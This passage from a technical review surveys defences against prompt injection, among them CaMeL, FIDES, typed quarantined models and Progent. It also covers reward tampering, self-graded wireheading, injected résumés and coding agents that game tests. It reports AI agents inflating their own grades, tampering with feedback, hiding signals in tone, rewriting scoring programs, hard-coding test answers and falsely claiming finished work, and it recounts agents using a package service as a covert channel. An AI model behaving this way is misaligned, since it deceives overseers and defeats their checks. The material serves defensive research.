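The assumption may be false even for ordinary models. A word's contextual representation depends on the earlier tokens, including the role tag, so the same word will usually have a slightly different representation under different tags. The two groups of representations might not overlap at all, and then an ideal observer would never confuse them. The model could still obey an injection, because it might make little use of the difference. Such a failure wouldn't come from missing information, and the formula doesn't cover it.

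Pant and colleagues then argue that untrusted text has to influence the model's output, since otherwise the model couldn't summarise an email, and that training can cover only a finite number of the endless ways to write a text with the same meaning. They conclude that training can't guarantee that a model will make the same decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, for every version of the text. This is a good reason not to treat test results as proof of security. But the model may still make the same decisions for versions it wasn't trained on, just as someone who has practised a finite number of sums may be able to do all the others.

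The property they examine also differs somewhat from resistance to injection. A model that summarised plain emails but refused to read encoded ones would violate the property without following any injected instruction.

The theorem doesn't apply to architectures that enforce separation, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, blocking attention between them, or having an outside program control which tools the model may use. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as exempt too, because outsiders can't forge its mark. Yet models with ASIDE followed 36% of the injections on one benchmark. The rotation guarantees that every data token has the mark when it enters the model, but not that later layers will use it, so being exempt from the theorem is no evidence of security.

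### Why a model can read past its quotation marks

A database finishes parsing a parameterised query before the data arrives, so no wording can turn a password into a command. A language model has no separate parsing stage, and a tag, offset or rotation only changes some of the numbers in a long calculation. The mark can make the model less likely to obey a command in the data, but the wording of the data goes into the same calculation and can make obedience more likely again. Suppose a model would obey an unmarked command half the time, and marking the command as data divides the odds of obedience by 150. The model would then obey about 0.7% of the time. An adaptive attack, which searches for wording that raises those odds, would return the rate to 50% if it found wording that multiplied them by 150.

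The model also has to understand its data, whereas a database only compares the characters of a password. To summarise Daniel's email, the model has to understand that he is asking for a reply, and it does so with the same network that it uses to understand the user's requests. A mark that stopped the model from understanding Daniel's request would spoil the summary.

Users sometimes want the model to act on quoted instructions, such as the installation steps on a web page. An agent that treated all quoted text as data, as a parser does, could describe the steps but never carry them out. Zverev and colleagues limit ASIDE to applications in which each text's role is known in advance. They leave general chatbots, which would have to infer those roles, for later research.

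Marks inside a model can therefore make it much less likely to obey quoted text, which is useful when a mistake would do little harm. But they can't guarantee that an agent with access to a bank account will never act on a stranger's email, so that guarantee has to come from software outside the model.

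## Typed values and separate channels outside the model

Software around a model can limit the damage from an injection even when the model obeys it. One design splits an agent's work between a model that plans and acts but never sees untrusted text, and a second model that reads the text but cannot act. It is meant to protect an agent the way a parameterised query protects a database.

### Two models and a controller

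Willison (2023) proposed an early version of this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *privileged* model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A *quarantined* model reads emails, web pages and anything else a stranger might have written, but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them. It stores untrusted text under names such as $VAR1 and shows the privileged model only the names.

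Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email, which is Daniel's invitation:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

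The quarantined model may answer Daniel as readily as Phi-3 did, but it can't send emails. The privileged model can send them, but it never reads Daniel's request. A name like $VAR1 is a safer way to mention the email than quotation marks, because it refers to the email without displaying its words.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then pass it to the privileged model. He later described a related design by other researchers, in which an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only true or false. A command hidden in a file could make the agent send the wrong files to accounts, but couldn't make it send them anywhere else.

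Willison called the two-model pattern "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Anything the user types is also treated as trusted, so an attacker could get round the protection by persuading the user to paste in malicious text.

### One request through CaMeL

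In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the notes from their last meeting. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. An attacker who can edit the notes could make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant would then follow its plan exactly and send the document to the attacker.

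The researchers' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but also records where every value came from. In one of Willison's examples, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees only this request, and turns it into a short program along these lines:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email, type=EmailAddress)
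send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow", body="A reminder about our meeting")
```

A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program one line at a time:

1. The rules always allow the assistant to fetch an email. The interpreter stores the email and tags it as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter gives the address the same tag as the email it came from.
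3. The rules allow the assistant to send an email only to a trusted recipient. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

If the email also contained an order to forward the whole inbox, the program wouldn't forward it, because no line of the program forwards anything and the email can't add one. If the email gave a false address for Bob, the quarantined model might return that address, but the check in the third step would normally catch it. An address that was wrong but trusted, such as another colleague's, would still pass the check, because the type guarantees only that the value is an address and the tag records only its source.

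Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, which simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It has 97 tasks, which testers combine with injections to make 629 security test cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its designers also showed that it could still leak information indirectly, for example when an attacker caused an error.

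Willison regarded CaMeL as the first defence with a credible claim to strong guarantees, but worried about its demands on users. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and people who get too many approval requests start approving everything.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks the source of each value. Its planner chooses one step at a time and can take some results into account, whereas CaMeL's planner writes its whole program at the start.

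Every value in FIDES has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the system combines two values, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

```
trusted            combined with  untrusted          →  untrusted
{Ann, Bob, Cara}   combined with  {Bob, Cara, Dev}   →  {Bob, Cara}
```

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. Another lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

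The first policy would soon block an ordinary agent, because reading a single email makes the rest of its conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by replacing any result that is less trusted than the conversation so far with a variable name, as in Willison's pattern. If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can send a question to a quarantined model and specify the type of answer. FIDES ranks these types by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A designer might decide that the planner can safely act on an untrusted true-or-false answer, because it gives a stranger only one bit of influence over the plan.

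Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner fetches the emails without their text entering its context, and the quarantined model returns true or false for whether they contain a meeting request. If the result is true, the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants into a new variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could use an email to add a false meeting, but couldn't use it to make the agent send a message.

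Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful injections and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
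| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped every injection in both kinds of agent. Hiding untrusted text let agents complete more tasks under the policies, but FIDES still completed only about 50% on average, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent with no protection. Part of this gap arose because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

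The zeros depend on two choices. Costa and colleagues treated a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the test shows that the policies work when the labels are right. A real email system would have to assign the labels without knowing where the attacks were. They also didn't count some attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successes, including ones that changed the wording of a message without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything private.

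### Only numbers and fixed choices

In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues left out the restriction on types of answer, because most of the tasks didn't need it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents around that restriction. Their quarantined model can send the planner only four kinds of value:

- integers
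- floating-point numbers, which can have a decimal part
- Booleans, which are either true or false
- choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance

The quarantined model can also store free text in a variable, but the planner never sees the contents. Jacob and colleagues allow lists of the four permitted types, provided the lists are short. A long list of numbers could spell out a sentence, one number per letter. A single very large integer could in principle do the same, so a careful designer would also limit the size of the numbers.

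One of the agents shops in a simulated online store. The user describes a product, and the agent searches for it, reads product pages and buys something. Customer reviews are the untrusted text. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is, including whether it makes sense. The planner receives these numbers and uses the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the page to decide what to do.

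To test this, Jacob and colleagues added an injection to one review of the product the agent was supposed to buy. The injection falsely claimed that the product was illegal and told the agent to leave the page. It diverted an ordinary agent in 31.7% of the cases where that agent would otherwise have chosen the product. It never diverted the protected agent, whose planner received only numbers from the review. But the protection covers only reviews. The planner still reads the seller's description as free text, so a command there could reach it.

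The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots, and the planner compares these with the user's private calendar. The third agent fixes bugs in software. The quarantined model reduces a bug report to a category, an estimate of the size of the repair, and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines. The results for all three were:

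| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The protection barely reduced performance when a few numbers or time slots could hold everything the planner needed. But the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to details in the wording of the reports that a category and a line number often can't convey.

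### Control flow and data flow

*Control flow* is the sequence of steps a system takes, including the conditions for choosing between them. *Data flow* is the movement of values into those steps. Restricting types prevents a stranger from adding a step to the shopping agent's plan, but it doesn't prevent them from supplying false numbers.

Suppose a product has five honest reviews with support scores of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, which gives a median of 4. One falsely glowing review could earn a 10 and raise the median to 4.5. Six such reviews would raise the median to 10, and the agent might well buy the product. A review that ordered the quarantined model to give a 10 would have the same effect if the model obeyed, so under the restriction a command can influence the agent no more than a convincing lie can.

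Jacob and colleagues exclude false content from their threat model, the set of attacks that a defence is supposed to stop. They argue that a lie doesn't change the agent's task, though they acknowledge that it can still do harm. This is a reasonable limit for a defence against prompt injection, but fake reviews could still lead the agent to buy a bad product.

Values can also determine which steps a plan takes. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious payment. FIDES hid the payment descriptions from the planner but showed it the amounts, which were treated as trusted. The planner classified a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. If a stranger could have chosen that amount, they could have triggered the password change with a single number.

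Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action, so any text there could contain an injection. In their design, a planner that never sees the screen writes the whole program in advance, with branches for situations that might arise. A quarantined vision model answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the program follows the matching branch. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

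An instruction on the screen can't add an action to such a program. But a misleading screen can make the vision model answer wrongly, and the program then takes a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. For example, the agent might click on an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice and end up on another website. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code, and asking a second model to check the first one's answers. Both checks missed some attacks, and making the second check broader caused more false alarms.

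A policy on actions is also harder to write for these agents. A request to send an email includes a recipient, which software can check against a list, but a click is only a pair of coordinates. The same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

Without the protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. With it, the agent completed 31 of those tasks when limited to a single plan and 62 (57%) when it could try five different plans. The higher figure applies only if the user can tell which of the five plans worked.

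### Checking each action

Software can check an agent's actions even if the agent uses only one model. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a single model read everything, but compares each of its tool calls with a list of rules and blocks any call they don't allow. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Progent follows the long-standing security principle of *least privilege*, which is to give a program only the permissions its task requires.

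In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. An injection could mislead this model too, so ordinary software compares each revision with the previous rules. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while those that add permissions need approval. In AgentDojo, only 6% of revisions needed approval. Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues approved every addition automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

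AgentDojo's attacks are static, and adaptive attacks had broken defences inside the model that looked just as strong on static tests. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attack of their own, which tried to persuade the rule-writing model that a harmful action was a necessary part of the task. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules:

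| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think making the command sound harmless also made the agent less likely to obey it. If so, the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

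The test used one small model, eight user tasks from each application and one template for the adaptive attack. It didn't include an automated search for better attack wording, or an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed. Progent also needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own tools on the same principle, but they describe the result as preliminary.

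### Integrity rules and the confused deputy

Narisetty and colleagues compare the newer systems with two rules that Kenneth Biba published in 1977 to protect important data from improper changes. Under the first, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust. Under the second, a program can't change anything above its own level. By these rules, an agent that read Daniel's email would lose the right to take any action that needed more trust than the email had, and nobody would have to judge whether the email was hostile. The planner in FIDES keeps that right because it doesn't read the email.

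Rules like these work only if every action goes through the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies this to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct connections to the internet, but nobody had treated a shared service for downloading software packages as a channel. The agents could use it to make requests to the internet and to leave messages for one another.

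Willison relates the most dangerous prompt injections to the *confused deputy*, another established idea in computer security. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own permissions. If a stranger's email makes an assistant delete the user's messages, the assistant is the confused deputy, because it has permission to delete them and the stranger doesn't.

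The confused deputy is an alternative diagnosis to data taken as instruction. Both fit the assistant that deletes the messages, but some cases fit only one. A model that is asked to classify a text, but also answers a question in the text about a group of crows, has treated data as an instruction without misusing any authority. The reverse happens when the meeting notes give a false address for Bob. The quarantined model may treat the notes purely as data and correctly report the address, but the assistant still uses its authority to send a document to the attacker.

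For agents with tools, the confused deputy is the more useful diagnosis because it leads designers to ask who authorised an action. Software can often check this, but it often can't tell whether a sentence is an instruction. The diagnosis also explains why CaMeL still needs to track where an address came from after the two models have separated instructions from data.

### When the data contains the instructions

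All these defences have trouble with tasks whose steps are in the untrusted text. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The steps are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack. A planner that can't read Alice's email has no way to include these steps in its plan.

Costa and colleagues define the tasks that avoid this difficulty. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task if the data turned out to be *d*. A task is *data independent* if at least one sequence is in the set for every possible *d*:

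```
S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ S(d₃) ∩ ... ≠ ∅
```

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. Following Alice's list depends on the data, since a different list would require different steps. In AgentDojo, tasks that depend on the data make up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

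*DRIFT* (2025) selects six open-ended AgentDojo tasks and reports that CaMeL completed none of them. DRIFT, a system that can revise its plan, completed 17.8%. An undefended agent did only slightly better than DRIFT, so the tasks were difficult even without a defence. Li and Wen (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that existing benchmarks underestimate this problem because their untrusted text rarely contains helpful instructions. Their benchmark has 60 open-ended tasks with helpful third-party instructions, and 560 injection tests.

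Even a simple rule can block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of permitted actions on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two current models. Without a defence, each model had already resisted the standard injections in all 20 attempts, so the list couldn't improve security on this test. It reduced the share of ordinary tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. The test was small and the attacks were static, so the list might still be worth the lost tasks against a determined attacker.

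The usual solution is to make an exception for particular text or actions, which security researchers call *endorsement*. With Alice's list, Progent would need the user's approval before letting the agent read other emails and post on Slack. If one of those emails then contained an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent would need approval again before adding that permission. The user would have to approve the first request and refuse the second, and might be tired of being asked. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in the area is the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

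The user has asked the agent to carry out the list in Alice's message, which gives that message an authority the other emails in the inbox don't have. Software could record this by labelling the message as an exception, and a digital signature could help confirm that Alice sent it. But a signature wouldn't show that the list was safe to follow, since Alice might have copied part of it from a stranger's email.

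## Whether the defences carry over to rewards, judges and tests

CaMeL and FIDES limit what a stranger's text can make an agent do. In the other three failures, the agent often produces the misleading number or claim itself, by changing its score, exaggerating its success or gaming a test, so it is less obvious what a defence should quote, type or separate. The simplest case is a model that marks its own work.

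### A model that marks its own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning on three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. A program outside the model scored every answer. For summaries it used ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording a summary shares with a reference summary. There were three conditions:

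| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside score |
| Honest | Yes | The outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions used the same prompt, so they differed only in whether the grade counted.

Africa and Ting first prove a lemma about when controlling the score beats doing the task. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action always yields an observed reward of 1, and that no honest action yields more than *r* on average, where *r* is below 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is also below 1. An agent that manipulates its score at every step earns

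```
1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1 / (1 − γ)
```

No agent can earn more than this. An agent that does one step of honest work, and then does whatever pays best, earns at most

```
r + γ / (1 − γ)
```

The difference is 1 − *r*, which is always positive. If *r* is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the totals are 10 and 9.2.

In the Selfgrade condition, the manipulating action is giving itself a grade of 1. The lemma identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it. It also doesn't imply that the answers must get worse, because a model can answer correctly and still give itself a 1. But if the model always gives itself a 1, right and wrong answers get the same reward, so training no longer favours the right ones.

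On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic too, but still got 75% of the answers right.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so separating the grade from the reward removed about two-fifths of the inflation. On the other two tasks, where answers were clearly right or wrong, the separation removed practically all of it, leaving inflation near zero or negative.

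Africa and Ting attribute the remaining 0.55 to overconfidence, but the experiment itself may have contributed. The Honest condition didn't reward accurate grades. Training reinforced whatever grade accompanied a good summary, so it didn't encourage the model to inflate its grades or to correct them. Some of the 0.55 may also reflect a difference between the two scales, since ROUGE can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

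The experiment also suggests what quoting and typing would mean for a reward. The grade was already typed as a number from 0 to 1, but this didn't help because an undeserved 1 fits the type as well as a deserved 0.2. The Honest condition came closest to quoting a score, since the training program recorded the grade without acting on it. But that was possible only because a separate score set the reward, so quoting a score seems to require channel separation.

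Separation may be less effective with more capable models. Africa and Ting warn that if a model predicts that people will read the grades it gives when deciding whether to deploy it, it might inflate them to make deployment more likely, even if they don't affect its reward. They didn't test this.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Africa and Ting's models could not reach the outside scorer. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can influence every source of feedback. To deal with this, current-RF optimisation changes which reward function the agent plans with, while *decoupled approval* changes which action the feedback is about. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses the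 rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action.

Suppose an agent can pick an apple, which the supervisor rates 1, or knock the device that records the ratings. The supervisor rates knocking 0, but a knock adds 10 to the next rating the device records. If the agent currently chooses each action half the time, the average recorded ratings are:

| | Picking | Knocking |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
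| Supervisor rates the other draw | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, half of the ratings for each action arrive just after a knock, so both averages rise by 5 and picking stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the expected training update if it adds the same amount to every rating.

The proof doesn't cover "self-aggrandising" actions, which raise only their own ratings. One example would be a speech that persuaded the supervisor to approve of such speeches. If knocking added 10 only to ratings of knocking, the averages in the second row would be 1 and 5, and training would favour knocking.

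They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. These are the results for ordinary reinforcement learning and for the version of decoupled approval that worked best:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
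|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental, and decoupled approval did no worse. Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. An approval rating takes account of an action's later effects, so the agent only has to maximise the next rating and has no reason to set up opportunities to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, and from 26% to 12% in the other version of the experiment. However, the simulated supervisor was unusually good, because its ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards.

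The tampering detector shows how a filter can fail against an agent trained to evade it. The detector had caught every episode of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. Like a parameterised query, decoupled approval doesn't need to recognise the attack it defends against.

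In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer, which made the second reward easy to earn. The MONA method used the same rewards but didn't let the second one influence how the model learned to write tests. The code then scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on a set of good tests the model never saw.

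A second task shows how hard it can be to close a route completely. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality useful for predicting the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when approval of the rewrite didn't depend on the decision. When approval was based on the result of a frozen model's decision, the hidden signal returned, because the frozen model also responded to tone.

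Farquhar and colleagues describe that last arrangement as "conceptually related to decoupled approval", though it plays out the rest of the task, whereas decoupled approval asks about a second action. The result shows that a separate evaluator is of limited use if the agent can still influence what the evaluator sees.

Good enough approval is also hard to find. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used one of MONA's gridworlds, where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. In the original researchers' published data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval led to none. Heath replaced the perfect approval with learned classifiers. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is little evidence about whether such agents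 would cheat, because Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and they had hardly learned to do anything.

### What a judge is allowed to see and return

Quoting has an obvious meaning for a judge model, which is to mark the work it is assessing as data. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, compared this with filtering in a simulated system for screening job applicants. The program put each résumé between markers and added an instruction never to obey anything inside them. It also had three filters, which dropped invisible text, removed disguised characters and deleted phrases that looked like commands. Barach tested different combinations on 72 résumés with injected commands:

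| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | 61.1% |
| Dropping invisible text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Markers alone | 0% |

The zero follows from the assumption that the screener always obeys commands outside the markers and never those inside. The screener was a short program, not a language model, and Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect the markers only partly. Akdemir and Levy's tests on real models, in which tags and warnings stopped most injections but not all, are a better guide. Barach's experiment does show how filters can fail, since the attacks that got past all three were reworded commands that the filters didn't recognise.

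Barach calls the markers "channel separation", but the résumé and the employer's instructions still enter the model in one sequence. The markers therefore count as quoting under the definitions used for the other defences, and they share quoting's weakness against adaptive attacks.

Typing can restrict either what a judge returns or what it reads. Akdemir and Levy's judges could return only whole numbers from 0 to 4, and some injections still worked. The restriction can't stop a judge from choosing the wrong number within that range, but it does prevent a hijacked judge from doing anything worse, as with the shopping agent whose planner received only numbers from each review.

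A judge could also read only structured fields, such as an applicant's skills, employers and years of experience. The nearest evidence on this comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% of them contained hidden text meant to influence automatic screening. In over 90% of these, the hidden text contained no command and instead added qualifications, most often lists of skills.

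Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer false qualifications to commands because many screening systems sort a résumé into fields before assessing it. A command such as "Hire Me" doesn't belong in any field and probably gets lost, whereas ten invented years of Python experience fit the experience field. If so, typed fields would mostly stop commands and let false qualifications through. This explanation is a guess about applicants' methods, and the study didn't measure whether any of the hidden text affected a decision. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models was common, so the preference may be an old habit.

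A hidden skills list can't be detected from its wording, because honest résumés contain similar lists. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for text that a computer could extract but a person couldn't see on the page. About 86% of the résumés their main detector flagged contained an attempt to manipulate screening. But this check would miss a false qualification in ordinary black type, and Barach makes the same point about ResumeShield.

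Channel separation helps with claims if it gives the judge evidence that whoever makes the claim couldn't write, such as the record of the agent's actions in the GroundEval example. It can also mean withholding information from the judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues' second judge corrected more errors when it didn't see the first judge's label.

Separation seems less likely to help when a judge rewards agreement. A user's thumbs-up reaches the company through the intended channel, without interference. Blocking that channel would remove honest praise along with the rewards for flattery. MONA doesn't help either, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, because a single flattering reply can earn its reward immediately.

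### Tests that the agent cannot change

For a test suite, the most direct kind of separation is to stop the agent from editing the tests. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked agents to improve small machine-learning models and tried four levels of protection. They first ran scripted attacks that tried both to rewrite the scoring program and to read the test data during training:

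| Protection | Rewriting the scoring program | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded every time | Succeeded every time |
| Score computed by a protected copy | Never succeeded | Succeeded every time |
| Test data blocked during training | Succeeded every time | Never succeeded |
| Both | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Each protection closed one route and had no effect on the other. When the agents were told only to improve the score, they tampered with the scoring program in about half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. The protected copy reduced successful tampering to zero, though it made the typical run 25–31% longer. Atinafu and Cohen used only small models and pooled results from two agent designs, so the figure of one half may reflect those designs more than agents in general.

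Models can still hard-code answers when tests are read-only, and Zhong and colleagues found that they also had subtler ways to pass contradictory tests. Some programs counted how often a test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched both times when a test compared it with two different words. Typing might help, since a test that accepted only plain text would reject such an object, but it would not stop a program from returning the expected answer as ordinary text.

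Making the tests read-only worked best against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing them. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero in all the models shown, since an agent can't tailor its program to a test it hasn't seen. But hiding them made the models worse at ordinary tasks, where seeing the tests helps a programmer find mistakes. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that decline.

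*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an agent can still game tests when it can neither change them nor read their code. The researchers gave two commercial coding agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to recreate it as a reusable library in a different programming framework. A set of 222 tests checked whether the new table behaved like the original. In some runs the agents could use the tests, but saw only each test's name and whether it had passed.

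A library does nothing until a web page uses it, so the tests operated a demonstration page that the agent had to build. The researchers then checked whether four important parts of the table, such as sorting and selecting rows, were really in the library:

| | Tests unavailable (6 runs) | Tests available (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 148–189 | 221 or 222 in 11 runs, 161 in one |
| Runs with a missing or unused part | 0 | 7 |

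In those seven runs, the agent had written some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding part of the library was either missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed that twelve parts were unused by replacing each with code that did nothing, and the tests passed as before. One agent reported that it had finished the components, although its program was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. The run with 161 passes was the only one in which the agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and its library was genuine.

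The instructions asked for reusable parts in every run, and in half of the runs with tests they also described the tests as an aid, not the goal. Ma and colleagues don't call the result reward hacking, because every test checked something the user wanted. It still fits the definition of specification gaming, since the agents satisfied the scoring process without tampering with it but missed the purpose of the task. Protecting the tests better wouldn't have helped. Adding a test that loaded the library into a different page probably would have, because the existing tests didn't check that.

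The experiment used one task and two agents, with three runs per agent in each condition, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. GPT-5.5 behaved this way in five of its six runs with tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 in two of six. Both agents reproduced more of the table's behaviour with the tests than without them, so withholding the tests would have given the user a real but less complete library.

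Completely hidden tests can expose this kind of failure afterwards. One agent in *SpecBench* submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table for the test programs it had seen. Hidden tests can't discourage an agent from writing such a program if only the visible tests affect the agent's behaviour. If a developer kept selecting agents by their hidden scores, those scores would become a target too, and Goodhart's law would apply to them.

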